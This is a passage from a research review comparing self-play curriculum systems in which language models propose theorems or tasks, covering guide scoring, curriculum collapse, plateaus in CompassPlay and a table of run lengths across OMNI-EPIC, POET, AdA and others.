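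Their remedy also uses the model as a guide, which scores each proposed theorem by how relevant it is to target theorems the learner has not yet proved and by how clean and natural it is. In fewer than 80 rounds, this system passed the level at which they estimate their best ordinary training method would stop improving. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because its total accumulates over many rounds of training, but it shows that self-play can remain useful for much longer than earlier systems suggested.

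The guide is a language model that judges another language model's proposals, as in OMNI-EPIC. But Bailey and colleagues measured success differently, by counting proofs of target theorems that Lean had checked, so a guide that judged poorly could waste training time but could not inflate the result. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) points to an older safeguard against sameness, which is to keep an archive with separate places for different kinds of behaviour so that one successful kind can't displace the rest.

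A list of targets can also show a plateau that isn't visible in the proposer's output. *CompassPlay* used 3,323 target theorems. With the direction reward and the penalty for copying, the learner had proved at least 2,010 of them by iteration 93. Reaching that total with the difficulty reward took 150 iterations, and the faster method used 40% less computation. But the faster learner had proved only 2,031 by iteration 150, so its last 57 iterations added at most 21 theorems, even though the proposer was no longer copying. Each method was run only once, and the remaining theorems may be much harder.

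The table compares the longest runs with OMNI-EPIC's. An iteration means something different in each system, so the lengths are not directly comparable.

| System | Source of tasks | Length | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-EPIC, with training | Language model | About 25 tasks | ANNECS-OMNI still rising |
| Enhanced POET | Random mutation | 60,000 iterations, 12 days on 750 processor cores | ANNECS still rising, more slowly |
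| AdA | Selection from 25 billion variants | Over a month | Novelty levelling off after about a month |
| *CompassPlay*, theorems | Trained language model | 150 iterations | Few new targets solved |
| Bailey and colleagues | Trained language model | 200 rounds | Past the estimated limit of ordinary training |

Both long runs with a language model as proposer worked towards a fixed list of theorems. OMNI-EPIC let its proposer choose any direction, but ran for only about a day. The table has no language-model loop that was both free to choose its direction and run long enough to reveal a plateau. Running one would be the most direct test of whether such a loop can keep producing new skills.
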